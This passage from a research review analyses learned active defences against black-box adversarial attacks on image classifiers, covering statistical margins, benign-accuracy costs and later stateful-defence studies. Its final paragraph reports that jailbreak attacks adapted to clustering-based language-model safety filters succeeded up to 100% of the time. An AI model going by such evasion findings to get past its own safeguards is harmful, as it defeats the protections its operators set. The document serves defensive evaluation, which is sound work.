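| Both learning, defender's best case | 1% | 14.56 | 18.06 | 8.66 | 10.62 |

With only 100 episodes, the success rates have wide margins of error. At 95% confidence, an observed rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate between 3% and 14%, and an observed 85% with a true rate between 76% and 91%. The effect of adapting to the fixed defence is therefore far larger than the sampling error. But an observed 2% is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 7%, and an observed 0% with a true rate up to 3.6%, so the differences among the results of 0%, 2% and 0% could be due to chance. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need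 about 300 episodes with no successes.

Against the adaptive defence, the new attack closed 47% of the initial distance, compared with 23% for the standard attack, a difference that the success rates do not show. The new attack's mean distance was 13.19 after 1,000 queries, 11.82 after 2,000 and 10.69 after 5,000. It was still falling when the budget ran out, but more slowly, and it was still far from 3.

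These margins only account for the choice of test images. Another training run with the same settings could produce a better or worse policy, and the tables report only one policy per scenario. Choosing the best of up to 30 trials can also bias the results if the choice uses the same episodes as the final test. Suppose 30 attacks all have a true success rate of 5%, and an evaluator tests each on its own 100 episodes. The best will typically score about 10%.

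When both sides learned at once, the outcome depended on the training settings and rewards. The 95% ranges for the two reported cases, 15% to 32% and 0% to 5%, do not overlap, so the choice of test images does not explain the difference. The team deliberately picked the extremes, so neither case describes a typical run. An average over repeated runs would be more useful to an operator planning to train a defence this way.

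### How BAGS and MNIST change the picture

Testing an attack only with its default settings can be misleading. With no active defence, BAGS with default settings ended at a mean distance of 7.22 on CIFAR-10, well outside the threshold, so an evaluator might have concluded that the unprotected model resists it. After training, BAGS reached 0.49. HopSkipJump had much less room for improvement and went from 0.42 to 0.41.

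The trained version of BAGS also needed fewer queries. With no active defence, it reached 1.26 after 1,000 queries, compared with 3.40 for standard HopSkipJump. Trained BAGS would usually succeed within 1,000 queries, so an operator who relied on the HopSkipJump figures might overestimate the protection given by a limit of that size.

BAGS also did much better than HopSkipJump against an adaptive defence. A defence trained against standard BAGS kept it at a distance of 20.00, almost where it started, but a new BAGS attack trained against this defence reached a mean distance of 1.18. Since distances cannot be negative, at most 39 of the 100 episodes ended beyond 3, so at least 61 succeeded. The same kind of defence had held HopSkipJump to a 2% success rate.

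On CIFAR-10, the new attacks could also transform the images, because changing their own settings had not been enough against the adaptive defence. This helped BAGS recover almost completely, but it helped HopSkipJump much less because the transformations disturb its direction estimates. How well the adaptive defence performs therefore depends on which attack the evaluator uses and which actions that attack can take.

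In a separate test, the team kept the attacks' own settings at their defaults and varied only how the attacker used the transformations, comparing values that researchers had set by hand in earlier work with values that an agent controlled. Against the fixed defence, agent control reduced HopSkipJump's mean distance from 9.29 to 5.04. Against the adaptive defence from step 4, it reduced the distance only from 10.09 to 9.78. Learning to control the transformations can therefore help an attacker a lot, but it does not guarantee success.

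On MNIST, HopSkipJump also recovered, without any additional actions. The adaptive defence kept the standard attack at 9.87, but a new attack reached 2.80, close to the standard attack's 2.61 with no active defence. The figure for BAGS fell from 10.45 to 3.10. HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, with its near-zero success rates, is therefore the exception among the four combinations of attack and dataset. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that similarity detection is especially effective against HopSkipJump on images with more pixel values.

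Adversarial training added a little protection to the active defence. On CIFAR-10, the new attacks' final means rose from 10.69 with the normally trained model to 11.39 with the adversarially trained one for HopSkipJump, and from 1.18 to 2.16 for BAGS. On MNIST, they rose from 2.80 to 3.89 for HopSkipJump and from 3.10 to 3.61 for BAGS. All four changes favoured the defender, which supports using the two protections together, but BAGS still ended well within the threshold on CIFAR-10.

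### Blacklight and OARS

The later version of the paper also compares the learned defence with the near-duplicate filter from *Blacklight* (2020). One of the attacks in the comparison is OARS, which Feng and colleagues used to exploit Blacklight's rejections. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), they tested six OARS attacks on four stateful defences, including Blacklight. Against each defence, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time.

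Tsingenopoulos and colleagues replaced Blacklight's rejections with misleading labels, which took away the feedback that OARS relies on. OARS then succeeded against Blacklight only 50% of the time. They used the default settings of both programs and gave OARS 200 extra queries per episode to tune itself. The lower success rate supports the case for misdirection but does not measure its effect, because the 99% was the best result among several attacks in a different experiment. A fairer test would run the same attack against Blacklight twice, once with rejections and once with false labels.

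Misdirection alone did not make Blacklight secure. The team's own adaptive attack succeeded against it 78% of the time. If each figure comes from 100 episodes, the 95% ranges are 69% to 86% for the adaptive attack and 40% to 60% for OARS, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

The team then ran OARS against their own learned defence, which had not been trained against it. OARS again succeeded 50% of the time, so the learned defence had no advantage over Blacklight. Retraining the defence against OARS reduced the attack's success rate to 5%. An operator who cannot predict the next attack should give more weight to the 50% figure, because reaching 5% requires knowing the attack and training against it in advance. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that active defences mainly protect against the attacks they were trained on, while adversarial training protects more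 broadly.

The table row for the adaptive attack against Blacklight on the adversarially trained model looks wrong, because it gives identical figures for BAGS and HopSkipJump. The two algorithms search differently and give different results almost everywhere else, so a copying error is the most likely explanation. The earlier version of the paper has no Blacklight scenarios, and the workshop version by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues doesn't include this comparison, so neither can be used to check the figures. Anyone who needs that row should check it against the version in the RAID 2025 proceedings (pages 611 to 628, according to dblp, a computer science bibliography) or ask the team for the original results.

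### The cost to ordinary users

The active defences had little effect on benign accuracy while attacks were under way. The normally trained CIFAR-10 model classified 91.69% of benign queries correctly without an active defence, and between 91.38% and 91.69% with one. The adversarially trained model's accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points from 87.76%. On MNIST, no defence reduced accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

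The losses were larger when the team removed the attacks without retraining the defences. The table shows the accuracy of the normally trained CIFAR-10 model with each of four adaptive defences.

| Attack the defence trained against | Benign accuracy with half the queries from attackers | Benign accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard BAGS | 91.55% | 90.91% |
| Trained BAGS | 91.38% | 90.95% |
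| Standard HopSkipJump | 91.59% | 90.48% |
| Trained HopSkipJump | 91.62% | 90.86% |

The condition without attacks is closer to normal use for most services. In the worst case in the table, accuracy is 1.21 percentage points lower than with no active defence. For a service that receives a million benign queries a day, this would mean about 12,000 more wrong answers a day.

The number of misled customers could be even higher. When the classifier's first choice is wrong, the second choice that the defence returns is sometimes right by luck. In the accuracy figure, these corrections offset some of the cases in which the defence replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Counting the benign queries that the defence misdirected would separate the two effects.

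### Why a plateau does not establish an equilibrium

The success rate levels off after several rounds of adaptation. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues interpret this as a sign of equilibrium, but they did not measure exploitability. A plateau only means that the latest rounds of training did not change the success rate much. In the two-query session game, for example, the defender's cost can stay at 0.5 for two turns before the cycle of best responses starts again.

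The distances did not settle as the two sides took turns to train. HopSkipJump's mean distance on CIFAR-10 went from 15.37 to 10.69 and back up to 15.69. For BAGS, it went from 20.00 to 1.18 and then to 16.07. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe the values as oscillating. HopSkipJump's success rate stayed almost flat in these rounds because nearly all of its attacks ended at distances far above the success threshold of 3.

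The final 0% for HopSkipJump comes immediately after the defence's turn to train. None of the nine scenarios in the earlier version freezes this last defence and trains a new attack against it. Another turn for the attacker could change the result, as it did for BAGS, whose mean distance fell from 20.00 to 1.18.

An evaluator could fill this gap by freezing the final defence and training many new attacks against it, using both algorithms and different random starts. The evaluator should then choose the strongest attack using one set of images and report its performance on another, to avoid the bias from picking the best of many trials.

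### Later tests of stateful defences

Other researchers have continued to test stateful defences, but with different attacks and measures, so their tests do not replicate the experiment. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) introduced a defence that was more robust than two older similarity filters, Blacklight and PIHA, in tests with six attacks and their adaptive versions. A new attack could still change this ranking.

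*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives a recent example of such a change. Blacklight detected the older, competing attacks in 95% to 100% of cases, but it did not detect a variant of the new attack that the researchers had adapted to Blacklight. An evaluation that used only the older attacks would have made Blacklight look nearly perfect.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, trace part of the problem to the way filters measure similarity. Comparing images and their parts exactly would take too long, so filters use a quick approximation. An attacker can exploit this by sending queries that are similar under an exact comparison but different under the approximation. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this on Blacklight.

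Their own detector works in two stages. The first stage looks for groups of similar queries and keeps some of its random choices secret, so that an attacker cannot easily predict what it will compare. The second stage examines how the classifier's scores change over time, because an attacker who chooses each query in response to earlier answers leaves a pattern in them. Frames from a security camera can be just as similar, but they lack this pattern because nobody chooses them in response to the classifier.

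In the tests, the detection rate reached 1.00 with a false-positive rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for an earlier defence. Even a false-positive rate of 0.06 may be too high for a service with few attacks. If one sequence in a thousand came from an attacker, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for each real attack at that rate. An operator could send flagged sequences to a person for review, but misdirecting all of them would mislead many customers.

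The second stage also depends on how benign traffic behaves. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of successive camera frames to be independent, but a person walking slowly past a camera could change them gradually. The detector withstood OARS, but that 2023 attack was designed to get past similarity filters, not to hide patterns in the scores. A stronger test would use an attack trained against both stages.

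Adapted attacks also succeed more often than unmodified ones against stateful defences for language models. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) studied a filter that groups similar requests from all users and judges each group as a whole. Adding it to an ordinary filter cut the success rates of two existing attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attacks designed for the new filter succeeded up to 100% of the time. The test covered 35 kinds of harmful request, so the 0% result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 10%.
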